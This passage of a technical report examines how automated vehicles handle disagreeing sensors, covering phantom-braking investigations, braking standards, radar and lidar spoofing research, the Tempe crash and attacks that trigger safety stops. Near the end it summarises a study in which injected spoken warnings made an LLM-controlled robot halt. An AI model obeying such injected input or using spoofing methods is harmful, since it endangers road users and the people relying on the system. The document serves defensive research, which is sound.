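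If the camera detector recognises a vehicle in the same direction as a radar echo that would otherwise be discarded, the software can accept the radar's distance and brake. For stationary objects, this amounts to an AND rule, so the software misses any object that either sensor misses. A pattern that stops the camera detector from recognising a parked truck would also make the software discard the truck's radar echo, however strong. Newer imaging radars also measure height, which lets the software tell a bridge from a truck with less help from the camera.

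### Fusion, separate channels and cameras alone

Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System is a typical radar-camera design. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent Honda a long list of questions about it. Honda supplied separate specifications for the camera and the radar. NHTSA asked about different stages of automatic braking, so the system responds in stages. It also asked what false positive rate was required and how the software handles false target tracks. Honda marked its incident data as confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how often one sensor misled the other. The design is still in use in 2026, and Honda is still correcting its software.

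Mobileye, the Israeli supplier whose warning system researchers also fooled with phantoms, separates the sensors into two channels in an architecture it calls True Redundancy. One channel uses only cameras, the other only radar and lidar, and each independently builds a complete model of the surroundings.

Mobileye's main argument is that a company can check each channel's error rate separately with far less driving than it would need to check how often both fail together. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both channels fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. The argument depends heavily on independence. If just 1% of one channel's errors also affect the other, joint failures occur about once in a million hours, 100 times as often.

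The two channels still need a rule for disagreements. In 2024, Mobileye described one it calls primary-guardian-fallback. A primary system proposes an answer, a guardian checks whether it is valid, and a fallback replaces it if it is not. This tolerates an error in any one of the three, but an attack that caused errors in both the primary and the guardian would get through. Mobileye uses the full set of sensors for its more automated products and planned to put those sensors in driverless Volkswagen vans from 2026. Its cheaper driver-assistance systems rely mainly on cameras.

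In May 2021, Tesla instead began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. A month earlier, Elon Musk had asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He argued that vision was much more precise, so improving it was better than fusing the two. That June, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, showed recordings in which the radar repeatedly lost track of a hard-braking car, and in which a car slowed needlessly because of a bridge.

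Musk's question is fair, and removing the radar ends such disagreements, including the benign ones. But it also leaves no other type of sensor to help detect a picture that fools the cameras. Tesla has kept this approach, and the driverless taxi service it started in Austin in June 2025 uses cameras without radar or lidar.

### Complaints about phantom braking

When a car brakes for no apparent reason, drivers call it phantom braking. In late 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software error could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking. Complaints about a different problem, sudden slowing under cruise control, were rising at about the same time. In February 2022, after 354 complaints, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 416,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By May, the number of complaints had reached 758,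 according to a letter from NHTSA to Tesla (2022).

The investigation ended on 29 June 2026 without any action against Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars, with 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports held by the company. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes cars typically losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is about 0.34 g, a third of what hard braking can achieve. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The investigators found no collisions and judged the hazard low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

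The closing document says only that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar-camera fusion to cameras alone in mid-2021. That fits the idea that radar had been filtering out some camera errors, but other software changed over the same period, and the document doesn't compare rates with and without radar. Complaints also rose with news coverage. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and the number of incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

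Honda's record shows that adding radar doesn't eliminate phantom braking. NHTSA escalated its investigation of the CR-V and Accord in April 2024, with 1,294 complaints from owners, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. Reports from all sources covered 47 crashes. Honda had suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limits, while many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* records a similar step for the Insight and Passport in January 2025.

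| | Cars covered | Complaints to the regulator | Complaints per 1,000 cars | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 1,182 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 1,294 | 0.4 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 106 | 0.4 | 3 |

Tesla owners complained four times as often per car, yet only the Honda reports include crashes. One likely reason is that the Honda complaints concern emergency braking, which can slow a car much more sharply than the cruise-control braking in the Tesla complaints. The figures are poor evidence for comparing sensor designs because they depend on publicity, how long the cars have been on the road and which owners complain, and nobody recorded the hours driven.

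In July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) told dealers that "software programming issues" might cause unexpected deceleration, and offered new software for the 2018–20 Accord and 2017–19 CR-V. The regulator's investigation also covers later cars, up to model year 2022. Another Honda bulletin for the same vehicles describes the update more gently, as enhancing the driver's experience by changing when and how much the system slows the car. The update covers adaptive cruise control as well as emergency braking.

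### Steel plates and parked cars

From September 2029, the US safety standard FMVSS 127 will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new light vehicles and test it for false braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes two such tests, both at 80 km/h in daylight.

In one test, the car drives towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those used to cover roadworks. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick. Steel reflects radar well, so the plate can produce a stationary echo in the car's path.

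In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy cars whose nearest wheels are 4.5 m apart. When the approach starts, the car is five seconds and 111 m away, and the dummies are only 2.3 degrees apart from its viewpoint. A radar that can't separate objects less than 4 degrees apart would merge them until the car was about 64 m away, and the merged echo could seem to come from the middle of the gap. A camera can see the gap much sooner, so a rule that requires both sensors should help.

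A tester drives each course with and without pressing the brake pedal. The vehicle fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. A car can still pass if it brakes lightly on its own. Braking at just under 0.25 g for one second slows it by about 9 km/h.

Carmakers can't meet the same standard by making the software ignore everything stationary. The car must stop without the driver's help before hitting a stationary vehicle, from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 80 km/h needs 35 m to stop, so the software has to start braking at least 1.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at that speed. If the software waits half a second longer for the camera to confirm the radar echo, the car hits the vehicle at about 45 km/h.

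The tests for false braking are easier than real roads. The standard excludes rain, fog and driving towards a low sun, and the car never passes under a bridge or sign, although both are well-known sources of false radar obstacles. Neither test includes the shadows that Tesla drivers described. A system could pass a handful of runs and still brake needlessly every few hundred hours.

Carmakers have the opposite objection to the standard. In Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), their trade association, several manufacturers and the supplier Bosch argue that the high test speeds will cause more mistaken braking. This is plausible, because stopping from a higher speed means deciding from farther away, when the sensors have gathered less evidence. But these companies would also have to pay for better sensors, which gives them another reason to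 object, and the article gives no measured rates of mistaken braking.

In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) adjusted the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test but refused most other requests. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the industry's court challenge was on hold in spring 2026 while the government prepared a change to the rule.

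That change came on 24 November 2026, when NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension isn't final. The agency says 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light, and it is asking for data on false braking. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver.

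### How much radar helps against an attacker

A projector, a printed pattern or a lidar spoofer normally has no effect on radar. To make radar confirm a false camera image, an attacker needs different equipment and has to match the distance, direction and speed of the object in the image. A moving car that the camera sees but the radar does not detect is therefore suspicious.

Radar is much less useful for exposing a fake stopped car than a fake moving one, because the filter that prevents braking at bridges may also discard the echoes of real stopped cars. Suppose the radar software reports 95% of moving cars but only 30% of stopped ones, and wrongly reports a car on 1% of empty stretches of road. If it reports nothing where the camera shows a moving car, the odds that the car is real fall by a factor of $0.99/0.05 \approx 20$. If the camera shows a stopped car, they fall by a factor of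 only $0.99/0.70 \approx 1.4$.

Researchers have also deceived radar directly. In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu used interference to make an object disappear from the display of a stationary Tesla Model S, and false signals to change the object's distance. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) describes a radio prototype that made a radar measure a car as braking hard or speeding away. The false distance and speed were consistent with each other, so a rule comparing the two would not have exposed the attack.

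Automotive radar sends out a rapid sweep of frequencies, which gives it some protection because the sweep's timing and slope vary between models. An attacker who gets them wrong produces noise or an object in the wrong place. *MadRadar* (2024), from Pajic's group at Duke, weakened this protection by estimating the radar's settings from the signal it emits. The prototype could then add a false object, hide a real one or make one appear to move. *mmSpoof* (2023) doesn't need this estimate because it alters the radar's own signal and reflects it back, much as a relay attack would do to a lidar with coded pulses. Changing the sweep at random should hinder an attacker who has to predict it, but does less against one who reflects the radar's own signal.

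The attacker also has an advantage in signal strength. A real echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal has to travel out and back, while a fake sent by the attacker travels only one way and weakens with the square. But most of these experiments used development radars or laboratory radios. They show that a fake echo is possible, but not how often a production car in traffic would brake for one, especially if its camera also had to confirm the object.

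Radar is useful against attacks that target only the camera or the lidar. An attacker with a suitable transmitter can spoof the radar too, and one who has broken into the vehicle's network may not need a transmitter.

Carmakers built these systems to cope with faults and recognition errors, and US tests cover the same problems. FMVSS 127 requires a car to detect malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver with a light. A jammed radar might trigger that warning, but a plausible false echo is not a malfunction, and no test in the standard involves an attacker. NHTSA came closest to addressing attacks when it asked Honda about radio interference from "automotive radars equipped on other vehicles and other sources".

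The public evidence on attacks comes mainly from researchers, who fooled production systems in 2016 and 2020. There seems to be no published case of a production car detecting an attack on the road because its radar and camera disagreed. Complaint records are unlikely to reveal one, because a driver whose car braked for an attacker's fake object would report the same thing the Tesla owners did, that the car suddenly slowed with nothing ahead.

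## What should a vehicle do when its sensors disagree?

After a consistency check raises an alarm, the vehicle still has to decide how to drive. If the lidar detector reports a car 40 m ahead and the camera detector doesn't, the vehicle could brake hard, ignore the car or do something in between. Most alarms in ordinary driving are false, so the vehicle needs mild responses that it can use often, as well as severe ones.

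### Six responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What the vehicle does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Drives on and collects more scans | Loses braking distance if the object is real |
| Slow down | Lifts off or brakes lightly | Holds up traffic |
| Keep the object but mark it uncertain | Plans a path that avoids the object and leaves room to stop | Brakes or swerves for a ghost |
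| Distrust one sensor | Gives that sensor's data less weight, or none | Ignores the sensor that was right |
| Hand over | Asks the driver or remote staff to decide | The person reacts too late |
| Minimal risk maneuver | Brings itself to a stop | Leaves a stationary vehicle in traffic |

The time available limits what the vehicle can do. At 50 km/h, it needs 32 m to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and 14 m if it brakes hard at 7 m/s². If a car that its sensors disagree about is 40 m ahead, the vehicle can watch for about 0.6 seconds and still stop gently, or for 1.9 seconds if it then brakes hard. Slowing down first gives it more time, because a drop from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance by 36%.

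A vehicle that stops relying on one sensor also has to drive slowly enough to stop within the range of the others. Suppose it ignores its lidar, and its cameras reliably detect obstacles only up to 50 m away. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², it can't safely go faster than about 65 km/h.

Handing over to remote staff suits a lasting fault, such as a dirty lens, better than an object that has just appeared. The staff may also be watching video from the camera that an attacker has deceived. Remote staff also give attackers another target. A British presentation listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) warns that a vehicle could receive unauthorised requests from an operator under cyberattack.

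### Why deleting an object needs stronger evidence

None of the six responses removes the object from the vehicle's list. Several of the defences described earlier do, and if the object is real, the vehicle can then drive into it.

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged object is real, $C_{\text{hit}}$ the cost of hitting a real object and $C_{\text{brake}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. If deletion leads to a collision whenever the object is real, its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{hit}}$. Keeping the object costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{brake}}$. Deletion is cheaper only if

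$$p < \frac{C_{\text{brake}}}{C_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{brake}}}$$

If hitting a real object is 1,000 times worse than braking for nothing, the vehicle should delete a detected object only when the chance that it is real is below 1 in 1,001.

Ignoring a detected object takes far more evidence than one alarm provides. Suppose 99% of the objects that a detector reports are real and the rest are ghosts, and a check flags 99% of the ghosts and 5% of the real objects. A flag multiplies the odds of a ghost by about 20, which still leaves an 83% chance that the object is real. Four independent checks of this quality would all have to flag the object to bring that chance below 1 in 1,000. One flag is enough to justify collecting more evidence, because a false alarm then does little harm.

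Adding a milder response makes deletion harder still to justify. In this invented example, the object is close enough that the vehicle must act now:

| Response | Cost if the object is real | Cost if it is a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 1,000 | 0 |
| Keep it and slow down | 100 | 0.1 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 1 |

Slowing down is better than deleting the object unless the chance that the object is real is below about 1 in 9,000. Hard braking is the best choice when that chance is above about 1 in 110.

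The ratio between the harm of ignoring a real object and the harm of braking for a false one depends on the traffic. If a lorry is following closely, hard braking could cause a crash. A ratio of 50 instead of 1,000 would raise the limit for deletion to about 2%. The check's result is also weaker evidence when an attacker is targeting the check, as in the attack that made CARLO discard real cars.

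### The cost of waiting in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the vehicle from a Volvo SUV. Nobody had attacked its sensors, but its software had trouble settling on what they were detecting, and Uber had programmed it to hold back in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

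| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Detected her by lidar as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Changed the label to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Changed the label to bicycle, then predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
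| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Changed the label to unknown object, partly in the SUV's path, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Changed the label to bicycle, fully in the SUV's path, and began withholding emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Disengaged when the operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. It had been detecting Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted that she would be in the SUV's way.

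The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators it had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because a false alarm could cause an extreme maneuver. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

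Based on its speeds, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h, ignoring brake response time. But removing the delay alone would have helped little, because under the 5 m/s³ limit full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up, and the SUV would still have hit her at about 56 km/h.

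Mild braking several seconds earlier would have done more. The SUV was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact and could have stopped in that distance by braking at 2.7 m/s². The software had not settled on a label for the object, but it had repeatedly detected something near the SUV's lane, which could have been reason enough to slow down.

The delay was one of several failures. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, but this is the company's own assessment of a scene its engineers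 already knew.

### What the standards require

The main vocabulary for automated driving comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International. In J3016, "fallback" is the response when an automated system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) summarises as where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk maneuver.

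At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the system responds to a failure by asking that person to intervene. The person then decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must reach that condition itself.

SAE International (2021) calls the use of J3016 "entirely voluntary", and *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) notes that the definition of a minimal risk condition sets no criteria for an acceptable stop. The British standards body BSI gives examples in *Minimal risk condition*. A vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once.

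These definitions fit a broken sensor better than a working sensor that is fed misleading input. A lidar that records a reflection in an attacker's mirror is working as designed, so the vehicle may have no failure to respond to under these definitions.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 and binding in the countries that apply it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimal risk maneuver no sooner than ten seconds after the request, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin the maneuver at once. At 130 km/h, the regulation's top speed, the vehicle would travel about 360 m during the ten seconds and another 160 m while braking. Separate rules cover an imminent collision.

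The regulation also says that a single perception malfunction without a failure should not cause a hazardous event. This provision comes closest to a requirement for handling sensors that disagree, but it leaves the method to the manufacturer.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving, which require audited safety management, credible test methods and continuous monitoring of vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026). One version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

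According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, than on pass-or-fail tests. The rules call the end state a "mitigated risk condition". They specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how, according to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle could stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

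For deliberate attacks, both UN regulations refer to a third, Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. The text on EUR-Lex defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its annex of example threats includes forged satellite navigation messages and interference with sensors, so jamming a radar or flooding a lidar would seem to count as cyber threats. A mirror or a picture on the road is harder to classify as one, because it doesn't interfere with any electronics.

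The reporting rules may have the same gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is draft guidance for the new rules, describes a reportable incident as a threat to a safety-relevant control unit. If a car braked for a projected image of a pedestrian, the manufacturer could conclude that it had no cybersecurity incident to report.

### Controllers that expect bad data

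A vehicle can also protect itself at the last step, in the controller that applies the brakes. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated an emergency braking system and an adaptive cruise control that relied on lidar. They altered the list of detected objects to imitate an attack's effects, rather than reproducing the attacks themselves.

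Missing objects did the most harm. When the car ahead disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, the vehicle crashed in 27.3% of motorway runs. The controller treated the returning car as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Ghost objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and most of them lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Objects that flickered in and out made the vehicle alternate between braking and accelerating in about half of the runs.

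The team then added three safeguards that worked without the raw lidar data:

- Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%.
- Limiting how quickly the braking force could change stopped the alternation in 78.5% of affected runs.
- Slowing down when detections became unstable reduced motorway crashes with a disappearing car from 27.3% to 9.4%, and lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

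With all three safeguards on, crashes fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. False braking fell less than with the three-frame rule alone, so the safeguards partly work against each other.

Slowing down is the most promising of the three, because it helps whether the missing car is real or not. The three-frame rule worked mainly because the simulated ghosts were brief, and an attacker who sustains a ghost for three frames gets past it. Limiting changes in braking force also weakens braking for a real person, as the Tempe timeline shows.

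The exact percentages may be unreliable. In the runs without errors, the emergency brake was set to act when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away. The paper reports that it acted in 6.1% of those runs, but also that no collision was less than 1.6 seconds away. Both can be true only if the controller's estimates differed from the actual values, a difference the paper doesn't discuss.

### Which sensor is wrong?

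When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one to distrust. A third sensor can break the tie if it measures the same quantity and fails independently.

Suppose each of three sensors is wrong in 1% of tests, and the vehicle follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 tests. If two of the sensors share a weakness that makes them fail together in 0.5% of tests, the majority is wrong at least 50 times in 10,000, which is only about half the errors a single sensor would make.

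An attacker will look for a weakness that several sensors share. If a vehicle with two cameras and a lidar decides by majority whether a pedestrian is ahead, one picture projected onto the road can fool both cameras and override the lidar. A mirror can fool both the lidar and a camera mounted next to it, and together they might override a correct radar reading. Radar is usually a better third sensor than another camera, but its software may discard a stopped car, so the lack of a radar detection is weak evidence that no stopped car is ahead.

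A vehicle can sometimes respond safely without knowing which sensor is wrong. If only the camera or only the lidar reports an obstacle, slowing down is reasonable whether or not the obstacle is real. Knowing which sensor is wrong matters more when the disagreement lasts, because the vehicle then has to choose which data to drive by, even if only to stop.

### Stopping in the lane with LD3

Localisation software works out where a vehicle is on its map by combining satellite positions, lidar and motion sensors. False satellite signals can gradually shift the estimated position sideways until the vehicle leaves its lane. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shen, Luo and colleagues proposed a defence called LD3, which checks the estimated position against a camera that detects the lane lines.

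Both sources provide the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane. LD3 keeps a cumulative sum of the differences between the two distances, like the one described earlier for small deviations, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. The vehicle then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in its lane. Pulling over would be riskier, because the vehicle can no longer determine its exact position.

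It still has to steer while it brakes, and either source could be the false one. LD3 gives less weight to the source that has recently reported larger distances from the lane centre, because following it would move the vehicle farther sideways. The uncertainty it assigns to the localisation is

$$R_{\text{loc}} = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sum D_{\text{loc}}}{\sum D_{\text{lane}}}} + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{loc}}$$

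where the sums cover the recent distances from each source, $P_{\text{loc}}$ is the localisation's own estimate of its uncertainty, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The formula for the camera swaps the two sums and uses the camera's own estimate. Suppose the localisation's distances add up to 9 m and the camera's to 1 m. With $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainties are 3 and 1/3, so the camera gets about 90% of the weight.

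Shen and colleagues tested LD3 on 562 attack traces based on recorded drives. It detected every attack before the vehicle touched a lane line, with no false alarms. While stopping, the vehicle crossed a line in only four cases, and it always ended up back in its lane. A simpler version braked as hard as possible but kept steering by the false position. In one set of motorway traces, more than 75% of attacks on that version still succeeded, even though the vehicle had detected them.

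The team also tested LD3 on a small research vehicle in a car park, at up to 14 km/h. They altered the vehicle's reported position in software instead of transmitting false satellite signals. The vehicle stopped within 10 cm of the lane centre when LD3 was running. Without LD3, it kept drifting until the team stopped it by remote control.

LD3 succeeds partly because its task is narrow. A vehicle should nearly always stay near the centre of its lane while it stops, so the software has a safe default that doesn't depend on which source is right. When sensors disagree about an object, and braking and driving on are both dangerous, the software has no such default. LD3 also needs visible lane lines, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a simultaneous attack on both sources could in theory defeat it.

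Stopping is itself risky. At the average speed in one set of motorway traces, 95 km/h, the vehicle would take 6.6 seconds and 86 m to stop in a live lane. Shen and colleagues argue that this shouldn't cause a crash if the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance. But their argument covers only traffic already following the vehicle, and a driver who arrives a minute later may not expect a stationary car.

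## Can an attacker use the alarm to stop the vehicle?

If a vehicle stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by making them disagree. This is usually easier than faking a convincing obstacle, so a check meant to resist attacks can make it easier to stop the vehicle. Stopping the vehicle, perhaps to block a road or disrupt a taxi service, is a denial-of-service attack, which is an attack that makes a system unusable.

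### Why disagreement is easier to cause than agreement

Without a check on whether sensors agree, an attacker who wants to stop a vehicle with a ghost has to place it in or near the vehicle's path and make it look like an obstacle. The ghost also has to last, or the vehicle will ignore it or soon drive on. A well-placed mirror can create such a ghost, as the Autoware tests showed. If the vehicle brakes only when camera and lidar agree, the attacker has to deceive both, as Khan and Hasan did in simulation. An attacker who only wants the two sensors to disagree needs to deceive just one of them.

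The attacker can also aim less accurately if the vehicle stops for an unmatched lidar object anywhere in the camera's view. A lane 3.5 m wide covers 6.7 degrees of the vehicle's view at a distance of 30 m, while a nuScenes front camera covers 70 degrees, so the attacker can use a range of directions about ten times as wide.

An attacker doesn't always need to fake an object to stop a vehicle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes lidar jamming as straightforward but usually detectable, because the density of points changes abruptly. If a vehicle stops when it detects jamming, an attacker can stop it by triggering that detection.

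The same paper reports that malware planted beforehand in the lidar of a real autonomous military vehicle cut off the point cloud and caused an emergency stop. The stop looked exactly like the response to an ordinary fault. The vehicle stopped because data was missing, and no check had compared two sensors, but the test shows that an attacker can trigger a safety stop in unmodified production software.

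Adding more checks can make it easier for an attacker to stop the vehicle. *Towards a formal notion of impact metric for cyber-physical attacks (full version)* (2018) models a surveillance system that sounds an alarm if any of its three sensors detects an intruder, so false data from one sensor is enough to set it off. Suppose a crude disturbance has a 30% chance of triggering each of a vehicle's three checks, independently. The attack succeeds 66% of the time if any one check can stop the vehicle, and 22% of the time if at least two must trigger. However, requiring two also means the vehicle will miss more real attacks.

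### Stopping a planner with ordinary objects

The closest direct evidence concerns planning software. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that make the planner replace a normal decision with an overly cautious one, so that the vehicle fails to complete its trip or is badly delayed. They call this semantic denial of service. The attacker could add only ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars, and had to leave the vehicle's intended path clear. The planner received the exact position and size of every object, so the planner flaws they found did not come from perception errors or a consistency alarm.

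The team's search tool, PlanFuzz, relies on planning invariants, which are rules about what the planner should keep doing in a given situation. For example, a vehicle following its lane should keep driving if every stationary object is outside the lane. PlanFuzz starts from a simulated scene, changes the objects at random and moves any that break the rule's conditions to the nearest permitted place. It keeps the scenes that bring the planner closest to a wrong decision and repeats the process on them.

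To measure how close a scene comes, PlanFuzz looks at the numbers that the planner's code compares. Baidu's Apollo, for instance, kept 0.4 m clear beside each stationary object. With objects just outside both edges of a 2.7 m lane, the width left for the vehicle was

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ m}$$

Apollo's default vehicle was 2.11 m wide, so the software treated an empty lane as blocked. The search can use the remaining width to measure its progress, because that width shrinks as an object moves closer, while the planner's output doesn't change until it plans a stop.

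PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware:

| Situation | Software | What triggered the flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A car following closely | Never changes lane |
| Passing a blockage in the oncoming lane | Apollo | A vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
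| Passing a blockage in the oncoming lane | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing still | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
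| Following a lane | Autoware | A car moving in another lane | Emergency stop |

In a full simulation, Autoware stopped about 10 m before two boxes beside a clear lane and was still there 30 minutes later. The team also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, past a box and a rubbish bin. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it produced a stop decision in every frame. Wan, Shen and colleagues simulated the same flaw on a motorway exit in *Demo*, where the sudden stop caused a rear-end collision.

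A camera and a lidar would normally agree about a cardboard box, so a consistency check would probably have raised no alarm in these scenes. The flaws are still relevant because they are hard to fix. Only one of the nine was probably a programming mistake; the other eight came from cautious settings, and the team warns that relaxing them could make the vehicle less safe. A designer who makes a consistency alarm less sensitive faces the same trade-off. The software is now old, so current versions may not have these flaws.

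### Has anyone attacked the alarm itself?

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers deliberately triggered a consistency alarm to stop a vehicle. Wan and colleagues left sensor spoofing for future work. Ganiuly and colleagues attacked emergency braking and cruise control, but those controllers had no such alarm.

The closest recent parallel is an attack on robots. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot controlled by a model that processes images and text. They added short spoken safety warnings to the robot's audio input, and in the worst case the robot stopped in 98% of attempts. They also tested seven sets of instructions meant to prevent this. Every set that made the attack less successful also made the robot respond less to real hazards.

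In the same study, two different warnings worked at least twice as well as the same warning repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence. A vehicle that requires two alarms before stopping could have the same weakness if one disturbance can trigger both. Warnings tended to work less well when a camera could check them. A single warning about an overheating motor stopped the robot 11% of the time, compared with 2% for a warning about an approaching child. The study tested only the models' decisions, and a vehicle's alarm works very differently from a language model.

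The argument that an attacker could use the alarm to stop the vehicle therefore rests mainly on reasoning. The severity of the problem depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm, which manufacturers rarely publish in detail.

### When robotaxis stopped in the road

Real robotaxis show what a provoked stop might cost, although none of the cases below is known to have involved a consistency alarm.

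In July 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A Mission Local reporter watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise car within 45 minutes. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, the cars stayed stuck until a technician arrived to reset them, which in the group's experience could take as little as ten minutes. In August, LAist reported that neither company had answered reporters' questions about why a cone had this effect. The cars may simply have stopped to avoid hitting an object directly in front of them.

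On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited for an answer. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

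A backlog like this can form quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 40 a minute. If 60 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, 200 are left waiting, and the last car in the queue waits five minutes for an answer. An alarm that sends requests to remote staff would cause the same backlog if it went off in many cars at once.

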